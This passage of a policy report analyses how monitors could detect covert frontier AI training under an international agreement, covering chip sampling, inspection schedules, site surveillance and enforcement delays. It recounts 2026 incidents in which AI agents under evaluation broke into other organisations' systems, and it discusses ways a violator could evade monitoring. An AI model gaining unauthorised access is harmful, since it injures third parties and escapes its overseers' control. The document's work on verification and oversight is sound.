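For each fingerprint, the owner must then produce the transcript of the run it came from. A small offline cluster that both sides trust repeats short stretches of the training and compares the results with the snapshot. If they match, the transcript shows how much compute the run used. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

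To catch a forbidden run with a chosen probability, inspectors must examine at least $s$ chips in each monitoring period:

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T} \times \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}, \qquad q = \frac{H}{a\,T\,C} \times \left(1-e^{-f\,T_m}\right)$$

- $p$ is the probability of catching the run.
- $q$ is the probability that a single inspection finds evidence.
- $H$ is the cap on training compute, in FLOP.
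- $a$ is the number of FLOP that one chip can do in a day.
- $C$ is the number of chips the owner has (not the training compute, as in the earlier formula for the length of a run).
- $T$ is the length in days of the stretch of training that inspectors want to catch.
- $T_m$ is the length of the monitoring period in days.
- $f$ is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.

Training with $H$ FLOP over $T$ days takes at least $H/(aT)$ chips, so the probability that a randomly chosen chip is one of them is $H/(aTC)$. The probability that a chip saves at least one snapshot in a monitoring period is $1-e^{-fT_m}$. Multiplying these probabilities gives $q$. Inspectors make $sT/T_m$ inspections over the $T$ days, and the formula requires the probability that all of them fail to be at most $1-p$.

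An owner of 100,000 H100s could reach a training cap of about $10^{25}$ FLOP in a year by running 314 of them at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of the chips involved will have saved one within 30 days. A single inspection then has a 0.3 percent chance of finding evidence. To have a 90 percent chance of finding evidence over the year, inspectors would need to make 771 inspections, or about 63 a month.

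Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to check the whole world for runs of this size. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

### What a faster answer costs

The next table applies the formula to the same owner with different deadlines, snapshot rates and alarm thresholds. The first row is Shavit's example.

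| Monitoring period | Snapshots per chip | Alarm threshold | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | One every 10 days | The cap | 771 |
| 7 days | One every 10 days | The cap | 1,456 |
| 7 days | One a day | The cap | 733 |
| 30 days | One every 10 days | A tenth of the cap | 7,718 |
| 7 days | One every 10 days | A tenth of the cap | 14,569 |

Shortening the period from 30 days to seven nearly doubles the number of inspections, because only half of the chips involved will have saved a snapshot within a week. More frequent snapshots would avoid these extra inspections, but each snapshot interrupts the chip, and all the other chips in the run may have to wait for it.

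The shorter period also moves the guaranteed date for a year of training above the cap only from day 395 to day 372, because the deadline is counted from the end of training. Inspectors would often succeed earlier because they take samples throughout the run. In the 30-day example, they have an even chance of finding evidence within roughly four months. But by the time that chance reaches 90 percent, the violator may already have the finished model.

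Shavit proposes lowering the alarm threshold and taking rolling samples. If the threshold is a tenth of the cap, inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding a run within 30 days of its reaching a fifth of the cap, because the guarantee starts at twice the threshold. This requires ten times as many inspections. The run may also still be lawful when inspectors find it, so the early alarm is most useful if the rules require developers to declare runs of that size in advance. An undeclared run would then be a violation whether or not it later crossed the cap.

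Frontier runs are easier to catch because they use so many chips. Suppose an owner has a million declared H100s and secretly uses 100,000 of them for the 165-day run in the earlier example, which crosses a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP on day 33. If inspectors examine five random chips a day, they have a 90 percent chance of finding an incriminating snapshot within about 11 days of the crossing, or by about day 44. This rate amounts to fewer than 2,000 inspections a year, which two inspectors could carry out by Shavit's estimate.

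These figures apply only if the records are honest. Nobody has a proven method for detecting forged transcripts, and Shavit notes that a violator might use more computation on a forgery than on the run. One possible safeguard is to make the owner commit to its training data in advance. But Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning that generates its data during training, and that is the stage a violator with a lawful model would most want to hide.

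Shavit's scheme would also leave some chips unmonitored. Many of the hundreds of thousands sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Others are used for scientific work such as climate modeling, which firmware cannot yet reliably distinguish from training, so the scheme would have to exempt some of them.

Baker and colleagues also propose devices outside the chips. Network taps would record the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure properties such as the chips' power use. Analysts would check whether the declared work accounts for what the devices recorded. Such devices could probably flag unexplained work within days, since they collect data continuously. Baker and colleagues expect that both the on-chip and the off-chip methods could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress.

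Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider verification in data centers possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Their scheme needs special hardware in the data centers and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until then, verification would rely more on inspectors with physical access.

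### When inspectors should arrive

How long a violation goes unnoticed depends on both when and how often inspectors visit. Suppose they always visit a site on the last day of a 90-day period and can make one surprise visit before then. On each visit they notice any violation under way, so the violator wants to start when the expected time until the next visit is longest.

If the surprise visit always falls on day 45, a violator can start right after it and have 45 days. Choosing the day completely at random does not improve on this. A violator that starts on the first day still has an average of 45 days before the visit, because the visit often comes late.

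Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, solved this problem for a violator that cannot tell whether the surprise visit has already happened. The inspectors should favor earlier dates. For a period of length $L$, they should choose day $t$ with probability density

$$\frac{1}{L-t} \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)L$$

and never visit between the end of that range and the scheduled visit. The violator's expected time is then $L/e$ whichever day it starts within the range, and shorter if it starts later.

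To check this, suppose the violator starts at time $t$ within the range. If it delays the start by one day, it loses a day of undetected work. It gains only if the surprise visit falls on that day, because it then avoids the visit and can work undetected for the remaining $L-t$ days. A density of $1/(L-t)$ makes the expected gain exactly one day, which offsets the loss, so every start date in the range is equally good for the violator. The probabilities add up to one when the range ends at $(1-1/e)L$, or about 63 percent of the period. If the violator starts at that point, the surprise visit has already happened and it has $L/e$ left.

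For a 90-day period, the surprise visit would come by day 57, and the expected lag would be 33 days instead of 45. This improvement depends on secrecy, but staff at a data center would probably notice a team of inspectors, and a violator that sees the visit can start as soon as they leave. If the visit falls on day $s$, starting at once gives the violator $s$ days undetected, and waiting for the visit gives it $90-s$. These add up to 90, so one of the two strategies gives at least 45 days on average, however the inspectors choose $s$. Remote checks of chip logs fit Diamond's assumption of secrecy better, because the owner need not know which logs someone has read or when.

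An average lag can also be misleading, because a violator may need only a certain number of days to finish a run. Reinforcement learning on a permitted model took 16.5 days in the earlier example, so a 90-day period has room for five consecutive runs of that length. If the violator picks one of those five slots at random, a single surprise visit has at most a 20 percent chance of falling within it. A 60-day run in the same period must be under way between days 30 and 60, so any visit between those days would fall within it. Visits every few months can therefore interrupt long training runs but are unlikely to interrupt short ones. If the chips keep logs, a later visit can still reveal a short run, but only after the model has been trained.

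### Looking for buildings

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. To find others, monitors could look for the buildings, the heat they give off, and the electricity they use. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six included satellite surveillance and five included monitoring of power consumption.

The most useful sign of a data center is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusually large for a building of about 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

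One test of automatic recognition in satellite images fits this pattern. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit of 10,000 chips rests on this single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines can also have steady loads. Officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. A utility can see that a customer is drawing 10 megawatts, but not what the customer is doing with it. A site with its own generator wouldn't appear in the utility's records.

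These methods could give warning of a large site well before training starts, because construction takes many months. They are much less useful for a data center that was already running when the agreement began. Switching a declared site from permitted to forbidden training would not change the building or its cooling, and might hardly change its power use.

Teague and colleagues found the same pattern for data centers on the seabed. Once such a site is running, its heat usually disperses too much for satellites to detect. Listening devices could pick up the hum of its transformers, but they would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km, mostly inside the other state's territorial waters, and many other installations hum at the same frequency. Construction is far easier to detect because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power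 cables such a site would need. Constant repairs would also bring ships back to the site.

Deliberate concealment weakens all of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out a hidden one, and they are less confident about smaller sites. In the running example, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 4.5 years for the full training run but could do the reinforcement learning in five and a half months.

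### Many small sites

A violator could avoid building one conspicuous site by training across many small ones. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agreement that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that a violator could still train a large model on many clusters below that limit, linked over the internet.

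In response, MIRI proposed also limiting the fast memory in an unregistered cluster to 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. In a simulation, this limit nearly doubled the cost of a secret frontier run and required five times as many sites. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so its numbers are uncertain.

The violator would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each to install and repair equipment. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, because someone might report it or an inspection of one site might lead to others. That is plausible for tens of thousands of sites, but the violator needs that many only if it keeps every site below the registration limit. The run described earlier, with 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, breaks the registration rule and needs far fewer people. Each site would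 draw about 6 megawatts, too little for satellites to find it reliably.

A violator thus has to choose between a few sites that are easier to see and many sites that more people know about. An intermediate number of sites is probably the hardest to monitor, and it makes the run only moderately longer. The earlier estimate was 215 days for the 20 sites, compared with 165 days for one.

Studies of verification differ over how much monitors should rely on finding undeclared compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because a training run can be distributed across many sites. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and put more weight on people who know about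 the work. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that chips are easier to control than to find, and expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as forbidden models become cheaper to train. MIRI is more optimistic because it expects the first count to leave a violator with very few hidden chips. So the disagreement is largely about how complete that count would be.

### People who know about the run

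People can reveal a violation at any stage, even before anyone has bought a chip. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. These methods need little new technology, so they could start sooner than monitoring devices. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal those people are, and how well they can lie.

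The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about the program. If each of them independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, a program known to 200 people has a 60 percent chance of exposure within 165 days and an 87 percent chance within a year. With 20 people, the chances fall to 9 percent and 18 percent. The 1 percent rate is illustrative. A state could choose people it trusts and threaten to punish anyone who talks, which would lower the rate for everyone at once.

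Unlike inspectors, intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent. They might intercept messages, recruit someone inside the program or notice that leading researchers have stopped publishing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. It also wants the Commerce Department to keep track of sales of American chips. Agencies may find it hard to share what they learn, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties would have difficulty checking it.

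Companies could also admit outside evaluators. An evaluator who could see a cluster's schedule might notice within days that thousands of chips were running unexplained work. METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data in 2026 is the closest example so far, although its purpose was to measure research progress. An evaluator who came for 11 weeks a year would have only about a one-in-four chance of overlapping with a 16.5-day run held on a random date, and a company that knew the dates could wait until the evaluator left. To be useful for detection, the evaluator would have to be there permanently, with access to records of all the company's compute and the right to report to someone outside the company.

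Even an evaluator stationed permanently inside a company sees only what happens there. Embedded evaluators would therefore be better for checking promises between companies than promises between states, because a government that wants to cheat can set up a separate program with its own staff and chips.

### Duties to notify

A law can also require developers to announce large runs. Under Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

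It matters a lot when the two-week notice period starts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP in a little over three days. If the two weeks began only then, the run could pass $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP before the notice was due. But developers plan large runs in advance and usually know that a model will cross the threshold, a point made in the Act's preamble. In practice, then, the notice should often be due before or soon after training begins.

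The rule fits covert runs poorly because it covers models that a developer intends to put on the European market. It generally leaves out research before release, and the Act exempts AI that serves only military, defense or national security purposes. An agreement between rivals would need to cover internal use and government programs too, and would ideally require notice before training starts, as in the War on the Rocks proposal for advance declarations.

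A developer that intends to cheat will not send the notice, but the duty to send it still helps monitors. They have to show only that an undeclared run took place and exceeded the threshold, not what it was for or how capable its model is. Employees also have a clear violation they can report on the first day of the run.

### What a yearly chance of detection means

Most estimates of how likely monitors are to find a covert program are informal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including a group aimed at covert projects, and ranks each group by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Shavit's 90 percent is a target that inspectors can reach by sampling enough chips, and the 98.5 percent in *Introducing Plan A* is a share of chips, so neither is a yearly probability of finding a covert program.

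Such a probability would also be easy to misread, because most violations in the running example take less than a year. The next table converts it, assuming discovery is equally likely at any time.

| Chance of discovery in a year | Average time to discovery | Chance within 165 days | Chance within 16.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 months | 27% | 3% |
| 90% | 5 months | 65% | 10% |
| 99% | 2.6 months | 88% | 19% |

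A system that finds 90 percent of covert programs within a year would fail to find about a third of full training runs, and nine in ten short post-training runs, before they ended. Months of preparation at a hidden site would give monitors more time. But a violator that misuses a cluster it already runs may need only a few days to prepare, so monitors would depend almost entirely on logs, devices and people inside that data center.

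Combining channels raises the chance of detection, but by less than it would if the channels were independent. Three independent channels that each had a 50 percent chance of finding a program in a year would together have an 88 percent chance. In practice, the channels are likely to fail together, because a state that disguises a building will also choose its staff carefully and use chips that never appeared in a register.

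## How late have past violations and incidents come to light?

Outsiders took between about a year and six years to expose the best-known secret nuclear sites. In the AI incidents of 2026, developers took between nine days and about seven months to notice what their own models had done, even though they had the logs. Nobody has publicly exposed a covert frontier training run that broke an agreement, so these cases are only indirect evidence of how long one could stay hidden.

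The table gives the time since the start in parentheses. Where only the month is public, the range covers every possible day. For the nuclear sites, "notice" means the date a government officially informed the IAEA.

| Case | Start | First known outside the responsible team | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | August 2002 or earlier (1–2 years) | February 2003 (about 2 years) | August 14, 2002 (1–2 years) |
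| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | Exact date secret, probably early in construction | September 21, 2009 (2–4 years) | September 25, 2009 (2–4 years) |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Spring 2007 (about 6 years) | April 2008 (about 7 years) | April 24, 2008 (about 7 years) |
| 400 smuggled AI chips | October 2024 | No date given | Does not apply | November 2025 (about 13 months) |
| Claude, fourth incident found | January 2026 | August 2026 (6–8 months) | No date given | September 9, 2026 (221–251 days) |
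| Claude, first three incidents found | April 2026 | July 24, 2026 (85–114 days) | July 27, 2026 (88–117 days) | July 30, 2026 (91–120 days) |
| Gemini | May 2026 | Late July 2026 (2–3 months) | No date given | September 18, 2026 (110–140 days) |
| Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12, 2026 (54 days) | September 10, 2026 (83 days) | September 24, 2026 (97 days) |
| Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | By July 16, 2026 (5 days) | July 20, 2026 (9 days) | Intrusion July 16 (5 days), OpenAI's role July 21 (10 days) |

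### Three nuclear sites

Iran began building an enrichment plant at Natanz around 2001. On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington. The group thought the plant would make reactor fuel. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published satellite images and identified the site as a probable enrichment plant. Iran confirmed that it was an enrichment plant when the IAEA's director visited in February 2003.

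The plant was discovered before Iran could use it. At the time of the visit, a pilot hall meant for about a thousand centrifuges held just over a hundred. Iran fed uranium gas into the first of them that June, and the main plant started up in 2007. Building the plant may not have been a violation, because Iran's arrangements with the IAEA then required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

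Fordow is a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran dates the start of construction to the second half of 2007, but satellite images suggest work was under way in 2006. American, British and French intelligence found the site and kept the discovery secret. American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching it for several years, which would mean they knew of it almost from the start, though they needed longer to be sure of its purpose. Iran disclosed the plant to the IAEA on September 21, 2009, apparently because it had learned others knew, and the American, French and British leaders announced the discovery four days later. Inspectors who visited in October found no centrifuges, and Iran did not start enriching uranium there until more than two years after the announcement.

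Syria came closest to finishing in secret. It began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, around 2001, and added walls and a roof to disguise the building's shape. American analysts noticed the building before they could tell what it was. In the spring of 2007, Israel shared photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor of a North Korean type. American intelligence officials later judged that it was close to operating by August. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on September 6, and Syria is not known to have run it before then. The United States informed the IAEA only in April 2008, about a year after two governments had identified the reactor and seven months after it was destroyed.

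In all three cases, somebody found the site before it could produce material for a bomb, mainly because the sites took so long to build and equip. A hidden data center would allow less time. A violator that spent two years on construction and then did the 165-day run from the earlier example would have its model about 29 months after breaking ground. If the data center were found as early as Natanz was, there would be months left to intervene, but if it took as long to find as Al Kibar did, the violator would already have had the model for more than three years.

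Smaller nuclear violations stayed hidden for longer than Natanz did. Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 and did not report it to the IAEA until 2003. It also tested centrifuges with uranium at a Tehran workshop in 1999 and 2002, and admitted this in October 2003. These activities needed no large new building that a satellite could spot, and in that respect they are more like a short post-training run on an existing cluster than Natanz or Fordow is.

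### A shipment of smuggled chips

Chip smuggling provides some evidence about undeclared compute. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced that four people had been charged with illegally sending Nvidia chips to China through a front company in Florida. Prosecutors said the group exported 400 A100 chips, an older model than the H100, between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments of newer chips.

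The public therefore learned of the completed shipments 10 to 13 months after they took place. Investigators knew earlier, since they stopped the later shipments, but the announcement did not include the date they first had evidence. Prosecutors say the conspiracy began in September 2023, more than two years before the charges.

On their own, 400 A100s pose little danger. They have roughly the computing power of 126 H100s, which would need about 36 years to do the reinforcement learning in the earlier example. They are also only about 0.02 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If that estimate is roughly right, cases like this one make up a tiny part of the trade, and the date when one prosecuted shipment was discovered is weak evidence of how long the rest stays hidden.

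### How OpenAI missed its own warnings

In each of the AI incidents of 2026, a model that a developer was training or testing gained access to somebody else's computers without permission. These were not secret training runs. The developer had not ordered the access and had little reason to hide it from its own staff. The dates show how long a party with full access to the evidence may take to notice an incident and report it.

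OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face itself caught and contained the intrusion, and announced it on July 16. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent without knowing who was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

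Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about unusual activity on its research systems. While investigating the alert on July 20, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and this match helped the companies realize they were investigating the same event.

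OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. Its technical report on the incident says that an internal team saw an agent getting forbidden internet access around May 26, 46 days before the break-in began. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation that later led to the break-in, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server, and they shut the server down. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the company conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

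These warnings make the detection lag harder to measure. The lag was nine days if detection means understanding the evidence, but OpenAI had received evidence of dangerous behavior before the break-in started. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Monitors of a training agreement could make the same mistake if the person who saw an unexplained workload did not know which workloads were forbidden.

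### From noticing to reporting

In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited almost a month after noticing the incident before it informed anyone affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, 54 days later. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, after another 29 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days in total rather than 83 because it starts from June 18, the US date.

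The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the Prime Minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on September 24, Australian time. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

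Part of the delay may have been deliberate. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare incident was not among the six, and that the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. It is reasonable to withhold details from the public until the victim has closed a security hole, but that does not explain why OpenAI took so long to tell the victim.

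Google did not volunteer its incidents to the public. In May, its Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models for several developers. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google says it made sure the three companies were informed, but the reports give no date for this. The public learned of the incidents about seven weeks after Irregular's notice, on September 18, when the Wall Street Journal reported them and Google confirmed them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google believed it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. The delay might have been longer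 without the Journal's report.

An agreement that relies on developers to report their own violations would face both delays, and a developer that cheated on purpose would have a much stronger reason to stay silent.

### One alert victim exposed the rest

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day, it had found its first three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27, though it could reach only two at first, and published its findings on July 30.

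The records had been available since April, so most of the delay arose because nobody had searched them for this problem. Anthropic writes that monitoring the logs as they came in would have helped to reveal it sooner. This suggests that an agreement giving monitors continuous access to logs could let them detect violations with much shorter lags than those in the table. But Anthropic's staff knew what they were looking for and could read everything their models had written. An outside inspector may get only hashes and power readings, and a violator would try to make those look normal.

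One discovery also led to another. OpenAI started the review that uncovered the Medicare incident because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start its own review, and on July 27 Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular says that the Gemini incident involved the same issue that affected other developers, so Google probably learned of it through the same chain of events. If Hugging Face had not noticed an intruder in July, the other incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer.

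Of these four victims, only Hugging Face, itself an AI company, discovered the problem without help. Services Australia and the two organizations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Victims would probably be even less likely to reveal a covert training run, because the run need not touch anyone else's computers. There may be no victim to raise the alarm until the owner starts using the model against others.

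### Violations nobody has found

A table of past cases can include only violations that have been found. Those that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing, so the observed lags understate the true lags.

The size of this bias can be large. Suppose that a number of violations all begin at the same time, that monitors are equally likely to discover each of them at any moment, and that the true average time to discovery is $M$ months. Somebody compiles a list of the known cases after $W$ months. The average lag on that list will be

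$$M - \frac{W}{e^{W/M}-1}.$$

If violations take 12 months to detect on average and the list appears eight months after they occur, it will contain about half of them, with an average detection lag of 3.6 months. Taking that figure at face value would make monitors seem more than three times as fast as they are.

Anthropic's fourth incident roughly doubled the company's longest known detection lag. At the end of July, its three known cases implied a lag of less than four months. In August, it found the oldest of the four, from January. Ynet's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reports that the earlier company-wide review had missed it, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that it involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, about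 3,400 times as many as before, and found no more cases. That makes further incidents of this kind in Anthropic's records less likely, although the first search had also seemed thorough. Outsiders could not do a comparable search for a program whose records they have never seen.

The nuclear record has the same gap. We know about Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar because an opposition group or an intelligence service found them, and the table would not include any site that both missed.

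No covert frontier training run is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that such runs would be found. By the autumn of 2026, rival powers had not agreed to limit training, so no secret run could have breached such an agreement. In many places, developers could lawfully train large models without telling anyone outside the company, and governments had not yet built the monitoring systems needed to catch a violator.

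## How long does it take to confirm a finding and act on it?

Governments can take years to respond after catching another government in a violation. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran more than four years after the public learned of its enrichment plant. AI companies have halted their own work within days, but a company cheating would not want to stop.

### Why detection alone does not deter

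Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, raised this problem when negotiators were preoccupied with detecting secret nuclear tests. In *After Detection* (1961), he argued that even near-certain detection won't deter a country that expects to prevent the reaction or tolerate it.

An earlier memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), considered four consequences a violator might face: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation to what it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public soon forgets. Restoration is also a weak deterrent because a violator who gets caught ends up no worse off than before. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even".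 The response in Gan's model is a form of restoration, since the leader only resumes its own AI development.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the response. Suppose a violator gains $G$ if it gets away with cheating, and loses the gain and pays a further penalty $P$ if others catch and punish it. They catch it with probability $p$ and, having caught it, respond with probability $q$. Cheating pays on average if

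$$(1-pq)\,G > pq\,P.$$

With pure restoration, the penalty $P$ is zero, and cheating is worthwhile unless both detection and response are certain. If detection is 90 percent likely and a response is certain, a penalty of one ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating. If detection is still 90 percent likely but a response is only 50 percent likely, the penalty has to exceed the gain by 22 percent.

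The injured side may have good reasons not to respond. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts Iklé's argument that a government may not want to endanger larger policies over a violation it can no longer prevent. Punishing the violator also means spending money on defense and risking a more intense arms race. Roberts adds that in agreements with many members, most may not feel threatened by a violation. Middle Eastern states, for example, did little about North Korea's nuclear program, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's.

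*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes the same reluctance in several cases. By 1927 Britain and France had tired of enforcing Germany's disarmament, and a few years after the 1991 Gulf War several members of the Security Council wanted to resume profitable relations with Iraq. A government that buys chips or AI services from the violator would have a similar reason not to act on an AI violation.

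### Where the time goes

Response time covers confirming the signal, identifying who is responsible for the violation, deciding what to do, and waiting for the action to have an effect. These steps can overlap, since a government can prepare sanctions while inspectors are still checking.

Confirmation is slow when the best evidence is secret. Ifft suggests in *Witness for the Prosecution* that intelligence agencies point inspectors to suspicious sites without revealing how they know, though he accepts that such hints are less convincing. He writes that after the United States failed to find the weapons it had alleged in Iraq, most of the world trusted respected international bodies more than any single country. An accuser may therefore have to wait for inspectors to confirm what it already knows.

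Attribution means establishing who ran the training and whether their government knew. Hugging Face found out whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI contacted it. A cheater would not come forward, and could make attribution harder by splitting the training among companies in different countries.

The decision to call a finding a violation is political. Ifft notes that inspectors under arms control treaties may report an "ambiguity" but leave that judgment to governments. International bodies tend to have slow procedures, and some require consensus. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council passed no resolution in response until July 2006, after a series of missile tests, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

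Some actions affect a run sooner than others. Cutting a data center's power stops a run immediately, but a ban on chip sales doesn't affect a run that already has its chips, so the 165-day run in the earlier example could still finish.

### Speed or certainty

Violations are rare, so even a good monitoring system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose monitors watch 500 large data centers, one of which is hiding a forbidden run. In a given month, their system flags a violator with 90 percent probability and an innocent site with 2 percent probability. It will raise about ten false alarms that month and, most likely, one true one. The chance that any particular alarm is real is

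$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 499 \times 0.02} \approx 8\%.$$

Suppose that each flagged site gets a second check, which takes three weeks and has the same error rates as the first. If the errors of the two checks are independent, a site that fails both has an 80 percent chance of being the violator. Failing a third such check raises that to 99.5 percent, but the two added checks take six weeks, and there is a 27 percent chance that the violator passes at least one of the three. The 16.5 days of reinforcement learning in the earlier example would be over before the second check was complete.

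Whether to wait depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Acting on the first alarm makes sense only if missing a violation is at least 11 times as harmful as responding to an innocent site. After the second check, acting makes sense even if missing a violation is only a quarter as harmful as responding to an innocent site. So monitors can order a short pause early, but sanctions or an attack should wait for stronger evidence.

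Governments have been both too quick to speak about suspected violations and too reluctant to confront them. Ifft recalls that during the Cold War, people mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. The resulting publicity sometimes pushed governments to make statements before they had analyzed the data. By the time he was writing, he thought the more common fault was reluctance to face inconvenient violations.

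In 1963 seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections they needed to settle such doubts. War on the Rocks recounts that Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, and that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

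### Iran, from disclosure to sanctions

The table shows how long the international response to the Natanz enrichment plant took.

| Date | Step | Months since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| August 14, 2002 | Opposition group reveals the site | 0 |
| February 2003 | IAEA director visits, and Iran confirms that it is an enrichment plant | 6 |
| June 2003 | IAEA reports that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities | 10 |
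| November 26, 2003 | Board deplores Iran's breaches but makes no formal finding of non-compliance | 15 |
| September 24, 2005 | Board finds Iran in non-compliance | 37 |
| February 4, 2006 | Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 42 |
| July 31, 2006 | Security Council demands that Iran suspend enrichment | 48 |
| December 23, 2006 | Security Council imposes its first sanctions | 52 |

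Confirmation took up only the first part of this period. By November 2003 the agency had documented years of undeclared work, yet the Board took another 22 months to call it non-compliance. The agency's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board waited 133 days after its finding to vote on a report.

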